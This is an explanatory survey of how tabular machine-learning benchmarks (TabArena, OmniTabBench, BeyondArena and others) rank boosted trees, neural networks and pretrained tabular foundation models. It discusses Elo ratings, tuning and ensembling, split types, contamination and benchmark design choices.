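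| Study | Families entered | Data sets | Tuning budget per method | Test splits | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorishniy and colleagues | Networks, boosted trees | 11 | 100 configurations, 6 hours | 1 | No overall winner |
| Kadra and colleagues | Networks, boosted trees | 40 | 4 days | 1 | Plain networks |
| Shwartz-Ziv and Armon | Four specialized networks, XGBoost | 11 | 1,000 configurations | 1 or 3 | XGBoost |
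| Grinsztajn and colleagues | Four networks, forests, boosted trees | 45 | 400 configurations | 1 to 5 | Trees |
| McElfresh and colleagues | Networks, boosted trees, simpler methods | 176 | 30 configurations, 10 hours | 10 | Often little difference |

The second and third conclusions conflict less than the titles suggest, because Shwartz-Ziv and Armon did not test a plain network with carefully tuned regularization. All five studies chose their settings on a single validation split, which turned out to affect the results.

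The data were another weakness. *TabArena* later checked the data sets of earlier benchmarks against its own criteria. Only one of the 11 used by Gorishniy and colleagues passed, and only one of those used by Shwartz-Ziv and Armon. Grinsztajn and colleagues had 12 that passed, and McElfresh and colleagues had 13.

### From 1,053 data sets to 51

The TabArena team collected all 1,053 data sets used in 13 earlier benchmarks, and two members reviewed them by hand. A data set had to come from a real prediction task, suit random splitting, leave between 500 and 250,000 rows for training, and have a licence that permits sharing. The team excluded duplicates, artificial data and tables derived from images or text.

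Many of the rejected data sets had little to do with practical work with tabular data. At least 16 contained images of handwritten digits or letters, and 118 were samples from physics equations. Another 68 met every other criterion but needed splits by time or group. That left 51 data sets, 38 for classification and 13 for regression (predicting a number). Some criteria require judgement, so the team published its notes on each data set.

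The team entered 16 models: six based on trees, five neural networks, three tabular foundation models and two simple baselines. Each tunable model got its default configuration and the same number of random ones, 200. The evaluation was a nested cross-validation in three steps:

1. An outer three-fold cross-validation divided the data into training and test parts. The team repeated it ten times for data sets with fewer than 2,500 rows and three times for the others.
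2. Within each training part, every configuration went through eight-fold cross-validation. The average validation score decided which configuration to use.
3. To predict the test rows, the team averaged the eight models that the chosen configuration had produced in step 2.

The 17 data sets with fewer than 2,500 rows have 30 outer splits each and the other 34 have nine each, which makes 816 in total. With 201 configurations and eight folds per outer split, one tunable model needs about 1.3 million training runs. All the experiments together took around 15 years of computing time.

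Earlier benchmarks mostly reported two regimes, default and tuned. TabArena added a third, which combines a model's configurations into a weighted *ensemble* instead of keeping only the best one. The procedure repeatedly adds whichever configuration most improves the average prediction on the validation data. It can add the same configuration several times, giving it more weight. The ensemble needs no further training because the configurations have already run.

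Averaging predictions helps when configurations make different mistakes. Suppose two patients returned to hospital. One configuration gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, and another gives 0.4 and 0.7. Each misses one patient at a cut-off of 0.5, but the averages are 0.6 and 0.55, so the ensemble gets both right.

### Elo ratings

The leaderboard ranks entries by *Elo*, a rating system from chess. Two entries play a match on each split of each data set, and the one with the lower error wins. The ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$ are then chosen to fit the results of all the matches as well as possible, under the assumption that A beats B with probability

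$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Only differences between ratings matter, so the team set the rating of the random forest with default settings to 1,000. At launch in 2025, tuned CatBoost was rated 1,475 and tuned RealMLP, a neural network, was rated 1,349. The 126-point gap gives CatBoost an expected win rate against RealMLP of $1/(1 + 10^{-126/400})$, or 67%.

Elo ratings reflect how often a method wins but not by how much. The team therefore also reports *improvability*, the percentage by which the best entry's error on a data set is lower than the method's own, averaged over data sets. If a method has an error of 0.10 on a data set and the best entry has 0.08, the method's improvability there is 20%.

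Elo and improvability can rank models differently. In the third regime at launch, LightGBM had a higher Elo than CatBoost (1,532 against 1,489) because it won more often. CatBoost still had the better improvability (7.6% against 8.3%, where lower is better) because it stayed closer to the best result.

A rating also depends on which other entries are on the leaderboard. Tuned and ensembled LightGBM had 1,532 points among 44 entries at launch, 1,483 among the 37 methods in *Thinking in Depth* (2026), and 1,411 in a list of 99 from October 2026, although all three scales set the default forest at 1,000. Updates to the benchmark may explain part of the drop. Another likely reason is that many newer entries beat both LightGBM and the default forest nearly every time, which brings their two ratings closer together. Mean ranks in the 2014 contest also depended on which other classifiers were included.

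### A different leader in each regime

These were the Elo ratings of the main trees and networks at launch:

| Model | Type | Default | Tuned | Tuned and ensembled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1,432 | 1,475 | 1,489 |
| TabM | Network | 1,348 | 1,455 | 1,552 |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1,206 | 1,450 | 1,532 |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 1,229 | 1,409 | 1,446 |
| ModernNCA | Network | 1,302 | 1,404 | 1,435 |
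| RealMLP | Network | 1,246 | 1,349 | 1,569 |
| Random forest | Trees | 1,000 | 1,150 | 1,201 |

CatBoost leads at default settings and after tuning, but with ensembling it drops to fourth, behind RealMLP, TabM and LightGBM. RealMLP gains 220 points from ensembling and CatBoost only 14, so CatBoost's expected win rate against RealMLP falls from 67% to 39%.

A study that stopped at tuning would have reported that trees win, while one that also ensembled the models would have reported that networks win. Both results would have been correct for the settings tested. Networks do not always gain more from ensembling than trees do, since LightGBM, a tree model, gains 82 points and the network ModernNCA only 31. Perhaps CatBoost's configurations make much the same mistakes, which would also fit how little it gains from tuning.

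Some of these leads are small. The 95% intervals of tuned CatBoost, TabM and LightGBM overlap. For the third regime, the team used a test on mean ranks, the kind that Benavoli and colleagues advise against, and found no significant difference among a group of leaders that included both a neural network and a boosted-tree program.

Ensembling also slows prediction. The ensemble takes about ten seconds to predict 1,000 rows, compared with about half a second for tuned RealMLP. A user who needs fast predictions might reasonably prefer tuned CatBoost, which takes 0.08 seconds.

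### One validation split instead of eight folds

The team also repeated the tuned-and-ensembled comparison with a single validation split (*holdout*) instead of the eight folds. Every model scored much worse, and the ranking shifted in favour of models that already contain an ensemble.

One disadvantage of a holdout is that it makes the choice of settings noisier. With 1,000 training rows and a holdout of one eighth, each configuration is scored on 125 rows. At 85% accuracy, the standard error is 3.2 points, compared with about 1.1 points when all 1,000 rows are used for validation in turn. The larger error makes the search more likely to pick a configuration that scored well by chance, and it also makes the ensemble weights noisier.

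Second, a holdout produces one trained model per configuration, while eight-fold cross-validation produces eight whose predictions can be averaged. Averaging helps unstable models most. TabM already trains many networks inside one and averages their predictions, so losing the average across folds hurts it less than it hurts a plain network.

The five earlier studies all used a holdout, so they may have underrated plain networks compared with methods that average many models internally, such as random forests. Because the TabArena experiment did not rerun those studies, it is unknown how much this affected their conclusions.

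### Models that arrive already trained

A tabular foundation model is trained on artificial tables before it is used on real ones. *Seldon TFM family* (2026), a report by the company Neuralk-AI, describes a typical training procedure. A program creates a random network of causes and effects, generates values for every node, and uses some nodes as features and one as the label. The model receives some rows with labels and some without, and training adjusts its weights to predict the missing labels. After training on a very large number of such tables, the model's weights stay fixed. Given a new table, it uses the labelled rows to predict the other labels in one pass.

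If $\phi$ stands for a possible process behind the table and $D$ for the labelled rows, the model approximates

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \phi)\, p(\phi \mid D)\, d\phi$$

The prediction is an average of the predictions from all the processes that the generator can produce, weighted by how well each process fits the table. Suppose there are only two processes. Under the first, the probability of a return to hospital is 0.9, and under the second it is 0.2. If the labelled rows make the first process three times as likely as the second, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the prediction is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.725.

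A pretrained tabular model needs no tuning by the user, which blurs the distinction between default and tuned settings. Its developers have already done the equivalent work, much as Holzmüller and colleagues did when they tuned defaults in advance, but on a far larger scale. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues, 2026) reports that training one copy of its largest model takes about 11,600 GPU-hours. By default, this model also averages 16 passes over differently prepared versions of the table, so its default entry in a comparison is already an ensemble.

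Early foundation models could handle only small tables. TabPFNv2 accepted at most 10,000 training rows, 500 features and ten classes, which ruled out 18 of the 51 data sets. TabICL could do only classification and could be used on 36. TabPFNv2's rank at launch depended heavily on whether the ranking included the data sets it could not handle. On the 33 it could handle, it was clearly the best model. On the full leaderboard, where the team filled in missing results with those of the default random forest, it came 11th even when tuned and ensembled. It still had the lowest error on 11 data sets, more than any other entry.

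The first ranking is useful to someone with a small table, and the second to someone who wants one method for everything. By late 2026 the choice between them mattered less. According to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), by Prior Labs, the limits of the company's models rose from 1,000 rows and 100 features in the first version to a million rows and 6,000 features in the latest. The largest table in TabArena has 150,000 rows, and the widest has fewer than 1,800 features.

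### Overlap with the test tables

Some foundation models also train on real tables, which could include the benchmark tables. A model might then reproduce memorized labels instead of predicting them. Developers usually check for overlap by comparing names and file contents, but a renamed and slightly altered copy would pass both checks.

Tenachi, Hezaveh and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?*, tested whether pretrained models do better on tables they were trained on. They compared 28 regression tables that the model TabDPT had definitely been trained on with 37 similar tables that it had not. If training on a table helps, TabDPT should rank higher on the first group than on the second, and by a larger margin than models trained on neither group. TabDPT showed no such advantage. Neither did a second model, Real-TabPFN-2.5, though that test included only one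 table from its training data.

This is reassuring only about large effects. Tenachi and colleagues say they could not have detected an advantage smaller than about one rank among the methods they compared, and one rank is enough to change which method leads a close leaderboard.

Many of the strongest models, including Kumo Tabular and the open Seldon models, train only on artificial tables and so cannot have memorized the test data. Their developers can still adapt the models to TabArena, because all 51 of its data sets are public. A developer who changes the table generator and keeps the change only if the benchmark scores rise is slowly tuning on the test set. Qu and colleagues report how each of their design changes affected the scores on 36 of TabArena's classification data sets. They kept at least two changes that lowered those scores, a new treatment of categories and a final stage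 of training on longer tables, because they found them useful elsewhere. This suggests that they were not just trying to raise their TabArena scores, but it does not rule out some adaptation.

### The leaderboard in late 2026

The TabArena team designed the leaderboard to accept new entries, and foundation models now dominate it. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, reproduce the full list of 99 entries from October 2026. The first 20 are all foundation models. These are some of the ratings:

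| Entry | Regime | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo Tabular (largest version) | Default | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| LimiX-2 | Default | 1,948 | 3.3% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Default | 1,859 | 7.6% |
| RealMLP | Tuned and ensembled | 1,476 | 15.1% |
| TabM | Tuned and ensembled | 1,422 | 16.2% |
| LightGBM | Tuned and ensembled | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| CatBoost | Tuned and ensembled | 1,400 | 16.7% |
| CatBoost | Default | 1,361 | 17.6% |

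Kumo Tabular has an expected win rate of 94% against RealMLP, the best entry that is not a foundation model. Trees and networks are much closer. RealMLP has an expected win rate of 59% against LightGBM, which it leads by 65 points, compared with 37 at launch.

Without ensembling, the order of trees and networks has reversed since the launch. Tuned RealMLP now has 1,406 points and tuned CatBoost 1,389, whereas CatBoost was 126 points ahead in 2025. The data sets are the same, and new opponents alone could hardly cause such a large shift, so the leaderboard most likely now uses a better version of RealMLP or better settings for it. The intervals overlap, so CatBoost may still be as good.

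First place on the leaderboard changes often. A TabPFN-3.5 variant led 89 entries in September. Kumo Tabular led 97 entries in the 19 October version that Qu and colleagues describe. It won only 49% of its matches against the runner-up, LimiX-2, but ranked first because it did slightly better than LimiX-2 against the other entries. *Seldon TFM family* reports that by 16 November a newer version of LimiX-2 led 109 entries, ahead of Kumo Tabular, with Seldon fourth. Seldon's interval overlapped those of all three entries above it. The top 12 entries all ran at default settings.

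The differences among these leaders can be tiny. *FTFM* (2026) lists the errors of five foundation models on each classification data set. Their AUCs range from 0.872 to 0.877 for predicting which customers will leave a bank, and more widely, from 0.850 to 0.872, on a data set about employees' access rights at Amazon. The leaderboard's 51 data sets are enough to show that the best foundation models beat tuned trees, but not to show which foundation model is best.

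### Equal configurations and unequal hours

Giving every model 200 random configurations equalizes the number of trials but not the computing time. At launch, the full search took 6,565 seconds per 1,000 training rows for RealMLP and 417 for LightGBM. LightGBM could have tried more than 3,000 configurations in the time RealMLP needed for 200. The extra trials might not have improved LightGBM much, but nobody has shown that. The team says that networks caught up "under larger time budgets with ensembling", which is a narrower claim than saying networks are better.

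The team stopped any configuration that took more than an hour on one training part. It ran TabM and ModernNCA on GPUs, where fewer than 0.1% of their runs hit this limit, but about 16% would have hit it on CPUs. The result for these two networks therefore assumes that the user has a GPU.

The search ranges also came from different people. The models' own authors supplied or helped write the ranges for all five networks, while the benchmark team compiled those for the random forest, extra trees, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost from earlier work. This could favour the networks. However, the team aimed to show every model at its best, and several of its members develop AutoGluon, a system that automatically trains and combines models, including boosted trees. Their ranges are unlikely to have been poor, since tuning raised LightGBM by 244 points. A stricter test would have two groups write ranges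 for the same model and compare the results.

### Judges who also compete

Several of TabArena's developers also built models that it ranks. David Holzmüller co-authored RealMLP, which led at launch, and TabICL. Lennart Purucker and Frank Hutter co-authored TabPFNv2, and Hutter is affiliated with Prior Labs, which sells access to its successors. The team disclosed these ties in the TabArena paper. Since then, Holzmüller has co-authored Kumo Tabular, and Nick Erickson, the paper's first author, has co-authored TabPFN-3.5. Both models led the leaderboard in autumn 2026.

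Nothing suggests that anyone manipulated the results. The code, data sets and predictions are public, so outsiders can check a score, and the model in first place in November came from a different group. A subtler risk comes from decisions with no single right answer, such as which data sets count as realistic, what score to give a model that cannot run, or how long a configuration may take. People who know a model well may regard the conditions that suit it as normal. But people who build models are also the most likely to know how to run them properly, so a benchmark with no ties to model builders might run some entries badly. Shepperd and colleagues' worry about expert and inexpert applications of a technique applies here too.

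Independent comparisons are the best check. Tenachi and colleagues, who belong to none of these teams, tested four foundation models on data generated from 316 physics equations, a kind of data that TabArena excludes. They ran every method at default settings and also tuned the conventional methods by trying 25 random configurations, with and without ensembling. The foundation models led whether the conventional methods were at default settings, tuned, or tuned and ensembled. The closest rival was a Gaussian process, an older statistical method well suited to smooth functions, which TabArena did not include at launch.

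### Conclusions about families that were not entered

Grinsztajn and colleagues asked in 2022 why trees still outperform "deep learning", but they had tested only four networks. Their measurements support the claim that those four did worse than trees with 400 configurations and one validation split. The measurements did not cover networks developed later, and within three years RealMLP and TabM were ahead of every boosted-tree program under a different protocol. Similarly, the results at TabArena's launch did not indicate how Kumo Tabular or LimiX-2 would perform.

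Some conclusions from a ranking still hold when new methods are added. If LightGBM beat XGBoost on most splits in 2025, adding fifty more methods does not change that result. But a single new method can overturn a claim that one method is best.

Occasionally a benchmark also shows how much room for improvement remains for a model family it left out. A large ensemble of all the models in TabArena clearly outperformed each model alone, so the leading model at launch was not close to the best performance the data allowed. If the ensemble had brought no improvement, that would have been only weak evidence of a limit, since all the models might have missed the same pattern.

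If the properties of a data set showed which model family suits it, researchers could reason about cases that nobody has tested. McElfresh and colleagues thought that boosted trees did better on large or irregular data sets. In *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026) searched the TabArena results for such rules, testing hundreds of properties such as the number of rows, the share of missing values and the correlations between features. After they corrected for the number of tests, no property was reliably related to the gap between networks and trees. Their predictions for data sets left out of the analysis were no better than always choosing the family that wins more often. With only 51 data sets, they could have missed a real but modest pattern. For now, someone with a new table learns more from running boosted trees,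 a good network and a foundation model on it than from examining its properties.

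## Rankings on other data sets and under other splits

TabArena's 51 data sets all suit random splitting, so its ranking may not hold for other kinds of tables. Two benchmarks from 2026 address this problem in opposite ways. OmniTabBench uses as many data sets as possible, chosen mostly by fixed rules and a language model. BeyondArena uses far fewer, each checked by hand and split to match its intended use.

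### Three thousand data sets

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTabBench*, started with 8,558 data sets from the public repositories OpenML, Kaggle and UCI and narrowed them down in stages:

| Requirement | Data sets left |
|---|---|
| Ordinary machine-learning data, not images or text | 5,975 |
| A classification or regression task | 5,613 |
| An identifiable target column | 5,440 |
| 5 to 2,000 columns and 100 to 2 million rows | 5,012 |
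| Not a duplicate | 3,847 |
| Neither too easy nor too hard | 3,030 |

The team used a language model to make the first three decisions from each data set's description and column names. They looked for duplicates by comparing column names, table sizes and the distribution of the target. This catches exact copies, but a copy with one row missing would count as a new data set.

The paper reports eight models, but its main text lists only seven. The eighth, a neural network for tables called FT-Transformer, appears in the appendix. The full set has three boosted-tree programs (LightGBM, XGBoost and CatBoost), four networks (a plain one, RealMLP, ResNet and FT-Transformer) and the pretrained TabPFNv2. The team ran TabPFNv2 on only 1,815 data sets because of its size limits. All the models ran at default or standard settings on a single 80/20 split with a fixed seed.

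To see how many data sets are needed for a stable ranking, the team drew 20 random subsets of each size and ranked the models on each subset. With fewer than 50 data sets, the ranks varied widely. Some networks and boosted-tree programs came first in some subsets, although TabPFN had the best average rank overall. Part of this variation is noise from the single split, so a benchmark of the same size with repeated splits should give somewhat steadier ranks. The ranks vary less in larger subsets partly because those subsets share most of their data sets.

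### A tie between families of different sizes

Jiang and colleagues also compared the three families by the best score from each and concluded that none was dominant. TabPFN won on 34.5% of the 1,815 data sets, the networks on 33.9% and the boosted trees on 31.6%.

But TabPFN had one entry, against four networks and three boosted-tree programs. If all eight models were equally good and chance decided the winner on each data set, the networks would win 50% of the data sets, the trees 37.5% and TabPFN 12.5%. TabPFN won nearly three times its 12.5% share. Taking the best of the four networks also means choosing a network by its test score, which a user can't do. So TabPFN could still be clearly the best single model of the eight, despite the tie.

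Other parts of the design may also have affected the results. Every boosted model had 100 trees, which is the default for XGBoost and LightGBM, but CatBoost normally uses 1,000, and Probst and colleagues' computed default for boosting was several thousand. The networks could train for up to 1,000 passes through the data and stopped once their validation loss had not improved for 30 passes, so the length of training adapted to each data set, while the number of trees stayed fixed. However, 15% of the networks' training rows were held out for validation, so it is unclear whether the design favored the networks or the boosted trees overall.

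The final filter removed 817 data sets using scores from four of the compared models: LightGBM, the plain network, RealMLP and TabPFN. A data set stayed if at least one of the four scored between 0.1 and 0.9. The score was F1 for classification and, for regression, $R^2$, the share of the target's variation that the predictions explain. Filtering on the compared models' own scores can affect their ranking. If all four scored below 0.1 on a data set but CatBoost reached 0.5, the filter discarded a win for CatBoost. If three of them reached 0.97 and the plain network 0.85, the data set stayed and counted as a loss for the plain network, although a score above 0.9 from that network would have removed it. Nobody knows how often either case occurred.

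### Random, grouped and time-ordered splits

The paper prints the full record for one of its data sets, a year of hourly readings from air-quality sensors in an Italian city. A random split that puts the three o'clock reading in the test set will often put the two and four o'clock readings in the training set. This is a fair test of filling gaps in the record but a poor test of predicting next month's pollution.

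*Beyond IID* introduces BeyondArena, which uses the split that fits the intended application. The paper gives the example of Alice and Bob, who have the same bank transactions. Alice wants to find fraud among past transactions. The cases she will examine come from the same period as her labelled ones, so a *random split* is right for her, and testing only on later transactions would understate how well her model will work. Bob wants to stop fraud as it happens. He needs a *time-ordered split*, in which every test transaction is later than all the training transactions, because a random split would overstate how well his model will work.

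A *grouped split* puts all rows from the same source on the same side of the split. It suits a model that has to work for new patients, hospitals or countries. Suppose a table holds ten visits for each of many patients, and the analyst wants predictions for new patients. Under a random 80/20 split, the chance that a test visit's nine companions are all in the test set too is about $0.2^9$, or one in two million. The training data will almost always include other visits by the same patient, so the model can do well by recognizing patients.

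The BeyondArena team measured the damage on two grouped data sets by running six models under both kinds of split. They compared the rankings with *Kendall's tau*:

$$\tau = 1 - 2 \times \frac{\text{pairs ranked in a different order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. For a data set on the running times of programs that solve logic problems, τ was 0.49, so about a quarter of the pairs of models changed order. For musk, where the task is to predict whether a molecule smells of musk and each molecule has several rows, τ was 0.60, so a fifth of the pairs changed order. Almost every model had an error of zero on musk under the random split, so that ranking was largely due to chance. These results show that the wrong split can change the ranking as well as the scores, but two data sets are too few to show how large the effect usually is.

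### One data set in eight

BeyondArena examined 1,128 data sets and kept 142. Most of the rejected ones were duplicates, did not represent a real application or did not come from a prediction task. At least one of four curators reviewed each of the 142, and 51% had two or more reviewers. Duplicates were hard to find because people often upload data again under a new name without crediting the source, so the curators tried to trace every data set to its origin.

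They also tried to hand some of this work to language-model agents, with little success. The repositories often lacked the necessary information, and the agents' output included fabrications and poor judgments. Jiang and colleagues relied on a language model for similar decisions. Their printed example prompt combines a description of earthquake records with column names from a file of top-rated films. This may be a slip in the example, but the air-quality record also contains an error, since it lists the share of missing values as zero even though −200 stands for a missing value according to its description.

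Of the 142 data sets, 103 have random splits, 21 have time-ordered splits and 18 have grouped splits. The team compared three pretrained models with eight conventional ones. It tuned the conventional models with 25 random configurations and also combined those configurations into ensembles. It ran the pretrained models without tuning.

The overall leader depends on the measure. RealMLP, tuned and ensembled, had the highest Elo rating, at 1,283 against 1,224 for TabPFN-2.6. TabPFN-2.6 had the lowest improvability, at 9.6% against 10.3% for RealMLP, which means its results were closer to the best on average. TabICLv2, another pretrained model, came first on the most data sets, about 33 of the 142, compared with about 10 for RealMLP.

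### Where pretrained models fall behind

The differences between kinds of data are larger. This table shows which entry had the best average rank in each part of the benchmark, and how many of the 351 possible pairs of entries differed significantly after a correction for multiple tests:

| Part of the benchmark | Data sets | Best average rank | Pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random splits | 103 | TabICLv2 | 75.5% |
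| Time-ordered splits | 21 | RealMLP | 43.9% |
| Grouped splits | 18 | RealMLP | 5.1% |
| 100 to 1,000 training rows | 52 | TabICLv2 | 46.4% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 38 | TabPFN-2.6 | 61.0% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 30 | RealMLP | 55.8% |
| More than 100,000 | 22 | RealMLP | 55.8% |

More than half of the time-ordered data sets have over 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the others, so a weakness on large tables would also look like a weakness on time-ordered ones. The team separated the two effects with a regression that predicted the rank of the best pretrained model, out of 28 entries, from eight properties of the data set. More than 100,000 rows worsened the rank by 8.0 places, and grouped splits worsened it by 5.9. After accounting for size, time-ordered splits worsened it by only 0.2 places, with a margin of error of about three places either way.

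The 18 data sets are therefore enough to show that pretrained models as a family do relatively worse on grouped data, but too few to rank most of the individual models.

A ranking can change even when the selection rules stay roughly the same. Twenty of the new data sets have random splits and a size that TabArena would have accepted. The pretrained models led on the TabArena data sets, but RealMLP beat them on these twenty. The conventional models' ratings hardly changed. BeyondArena points out that several of the new tables are near TabArena's upper size limit and that many have a large number of columns or categories. Chance could also have contributed, since twenty data sets are well within the range where Jiang and colleagues saw ranks change widely. Another possible explanation is that developers had adapted their pretrained models to TabArena's public data sets.

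Pretrained models are improving quickly on the harder data. In September 2026 Prior Labs reported in *TabPFN-3.5* that its new model ranked first overall on a version of BeyondArena with fewer splits per data set. Tuned networks still led on the grouped, time-ordered and large parts of the benchmark, but on tables with up to 100,000 rows the new model matched the best conventional models on grouped and time-ordered data.

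### Missing results and preprocessing

The BeyondArena team did not run TabPFN-2.6 or TabDPT, the third pretrained model, on the 22 largest data sets. For the overall ranking, it filled in the scores of a random forest at default settings, a harsh substitution like the one in the 2014 study's mean ranks. TabPFN-2.6 has an average rank of 8.9 among 27 entries, and the default forest has 20.1. If the filled-in ranks also averaged 20.1, TabPFN-2.6's average on the 120 data sets where it ran was

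$$\frac{142 \times 8.9 - 22 \times 20.1}{120} \approx 6.8$$

which is better than the 7.2 that put RealMLP first overall. The substitution may therefore have cost TabPFN-2.6 the lead in average rank.

However, it does not explain the weakness on large tables. TabICLv2 ran on all 142 data sets, and the team added TabPFN-3, which could also handle the large ones. Both fell far behind the tuned conventional models on the large data sets.

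Preprocessing also affects the ranks. In some grouped data sets every row has its own label, as when a hospital's patients have different outcomes. The team removed the column that identifies the group from these data sets so that models would not overfit to it. When the team kept the column, six of the 21 pairs among seven models changed order (τ = 0.43). Most models did better without the column, but TabPFN-2.6 did considerably better with it. The team acknowledges that its standard procedure puts TabPFN-2.6 at a disadvantage.

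Prior Labs gave its own models the group column when it tested TabPFN-3.5. Test groups don't appear in the training data, so the column provides no information about their labels, but a model can use it to tell which training rows belong together. Some of the progress on grouped data may therefore come from the extra column rather than from the new model. A fair comparison would let every model use the column if it helped on validation data, and the BeyondArena team recommends that future tuning searches include such choices.

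The ranking also depends on calibration, which adjusts predicted probabilities to match how often the predicted outcomes occur. Calibration can improve log loss, the benchmark's measure for tasks with three or more classes. It helped most models, especially tree-based ones, but made TabPFN-2.6 and RealMLP worse. The published ranking favours those two models on these tasks because it omits calibration.

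### What a collection of data sets stands for

An average rank describes the data sets it was computed on. Applying it to other data sets requires an assumption about where the original ones came from. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark of 108 tables that contain both text and numbers, treats its data sets as random draws from a larger population. The goal is then to estimate the *oracle ranking*, which is the ranking that the whole population would give.

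Researchers can't observe the oracle ranking, but they can estimate how close a benchmark comes to it by dividing the benchmark into two halves and comparing their rankings. Because both halves contain sampling error, they disagree with each other more than either disagrees with the oracle, by a factor of 1.4 to 2 according to the theory in *STRABLE*. If two halves put 10% of the pairs in a different order, each has about 5% to 7% of them wrong. *STRABLE* uses this method to estimate that its full benchmark comes close to the oracle ranking.

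The method measures only sampling error. If the data sets come from the wrong population, both halves will give the same wrong ranking. OmniTabBench's population is roughly whatever people upload to three public sites, and BeyondArena's is published prediction tasks that the curators thought someone would solve in practice with models for tables. Neither includes the private data of companies and hospitals unless someone has released it.

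How often one model beats another also depends on the mix of data sets. Suppose model A beats model B on 60% of data sets with random splits and 30% of those with grouped splits. If 90% of the data sets in a collection have random splits and the rest have grouped splits, A wins on 57% of them. If half have grouped splits, A wins on 45%. Neither average is much use to someone who knows that their own data are grouped, because A wins on 30% of such data sets whatever the mix.

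### Number or selection

More data sets reduce sampling error but not errors that affect the whole collection, such as random splits where the application needs grouped ones. Suppose the difference in rank between two models has a standard deviation $s$ across data sets, and flaws in the collection shift its average by $b$. The typical error of the measured average over $N$ data sets is

$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{s^2}{N}}$$

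With an invented but plausible $s$ of 3 ranks, the errors are:

| Data sets | Shift from flaws | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 142 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3,030 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 3,030 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

A shift of half a rank would make 3,030 data sets about as informative as 36 flawless ones. Nobody has measured the shift for OmniTabBench, so this does not prove that the smaller benchmark is more accurate. Hand selection can also cause a shift, because it depends on the curators' judgement. BeyondArena's developers include people who built RealMLP, TabPFN-2.6 and TabICLv2, although their published results are not very favourable to the pretrained models.

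Choosing carefully from a fixed set of candidate data sets can save a good deal of computing. In *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, Gusev and Zaytsev (2026) looked for small subsets of a benchmark's data sets that reproduce the full benchmark's ranking. They described each data set by a list of numbers, such as its size and the typical shape of its series, without using the scores of the compared models. One of their methods, *farthest-first selection*, starts with the data set farthest from the average description and keeps adding the one farthest from those already chosen.

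In time-series classification, the ranking of 35 methods on five selected data sets had a correlation of 0.95 with their ranking on all 112. Selection also did better than random choice on 57 language tasks, but it gave little or no improvement on 30 data sets for recommender systems. Gusev and Zaytsev traced the difference to the descriptions of the data sets. In a simulation, farthest-first selection cut the error in ranks by almost half when the descriptions reflected what makes models succeed, but by only 6% when they were mostly noise.

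A typical selection method needed five time-series data sets to reach an average correlation of 0.90, but 11 before the lower end of the 95% interval reached 0.90, so five data sets are less dependable than the average suggests. A subset can also closely reproduce the overall order but get the winner wrong. On the language tasks, farthest-first selection preserved the full ranking better than random choice did, but it did worse on a measure that depends on how high the true leader is placed.

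*TabMF* (2026) provides similar evidence for ordinary tables. The ranking of classifiers on three data sets, selected with descriptions learned by a pretrained model, had a correlation of 0.929 with the full ranking, compared with 0.777 for three random data sets. With a different selection rule, the correlation was 0.823.

All these studies take the full benchmark's ranking as correct. A subset that reproduces this ranking perfectly also reproduces any bias from the benchmark's splits or choice of data. Such subsets save computing time during development, but they can't show whether a ranking holds on other data.

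### Properties that predict the winner

Users would not need to rely on averages if a table's properties predicted which model family does best on it. Jiang and colleagues found several significant differences between the data sets on which each family won. Categorical columns made up 57% of the columns on average where a network won, 44% where boosted trees won and 37% where TabPFN won. TabPFN also won on smaller tables, which averaged 2,773 rows, against 6,144 for the trees and 8,260 for the networks.

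With 1,815 data sets, even modest differences between averages are statistically significant, but the groups can still overlap so much that the property is little help in choosing a model. The explanations are uncertain too. Jiang and colleagues found that trees won on tables with more skewed columns and attribute this to trees coping better with raw, skewed values. But they had clipped extreme values in the numerical columns and evened out the distributions before training any model, so most of the skew was already gone.

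Herre and colleagues, who found no property that reliably separated networks from trees on TabArena, also compared pretrained models with conventional ones. One property, a measure of how unevenly information is spread over the columns, was reliably related to the gap between these two families. It did not help predict which family would do better on data sets left out of the analysis.

TabICLv2 tended to do better than TabPFN-2.6 on tables whose columns largely repeat one another, and taking this into account improved predictions of how the two models would compare on left-out data sets. An experiment on an artificial task supported the link. Adding many unrelated noise columns hurt TabICLv2 more than TabPFN-2.6, and replacing those columns with near-copies of each other removed most of TabICLv2's disadvantage.

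The effects were much stronger in the BeyondArena regression because its data sets vary more. TabArena has few tables with over 100,000 training rows and none with grouped splits, so the two properties that mattered most could have little effect there. The eight properties together explained 59% of the variation in the best pretrained model's rank. That figure comes from the same 142 data sets used to fit the regression, so predictions for new ones would probably be less accurate.

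### Using an average rank for one data set

The model that performs best on average is often not the best choice for a particular data set. RealMLP had the highest rating in BeyondArena but came first on only about 7% of the data sets. At least one pretrained model matched or beat every conventional model on 70% of them. On the other 30%, a user who tried only pretrained models would have missed the best result.

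The number of splits matters more for a result on a single data set than for an average across data sets. BeyondArena reports that cutting its benchmark to one split per data set changed the models' overall win rates by less than one percentage point on average, but win rates on some individual data sets moved by more than 20 points. OmniTabBench's use of a single split is therefore a minor problem for its average ranks, but users should not rely on its result for the data set most like their own.

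An average rank is most useful for drawing up a shortlist, if it comes from data sets of similar size and a split that matches the application. For a table of 5,000 rows with a random split, BeyondArena's results suggest starting with TabPFN-2.6 or a newer pretrained model. For a million rows, a tuned RealMLP would be a better first choice. The user can then compare the candidates on their own data, using the same kind of split.

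The more test data users have, the less weight they should give the benchmark relative to their own comparison. With 200 test cases, chance can easily hide the difference between two good models, so if their scores are close, the average rank over dozens of similar data sets is probably the better guide. With 50,000 independent test cases, chance matters much less, and users should rely on their own comparison.

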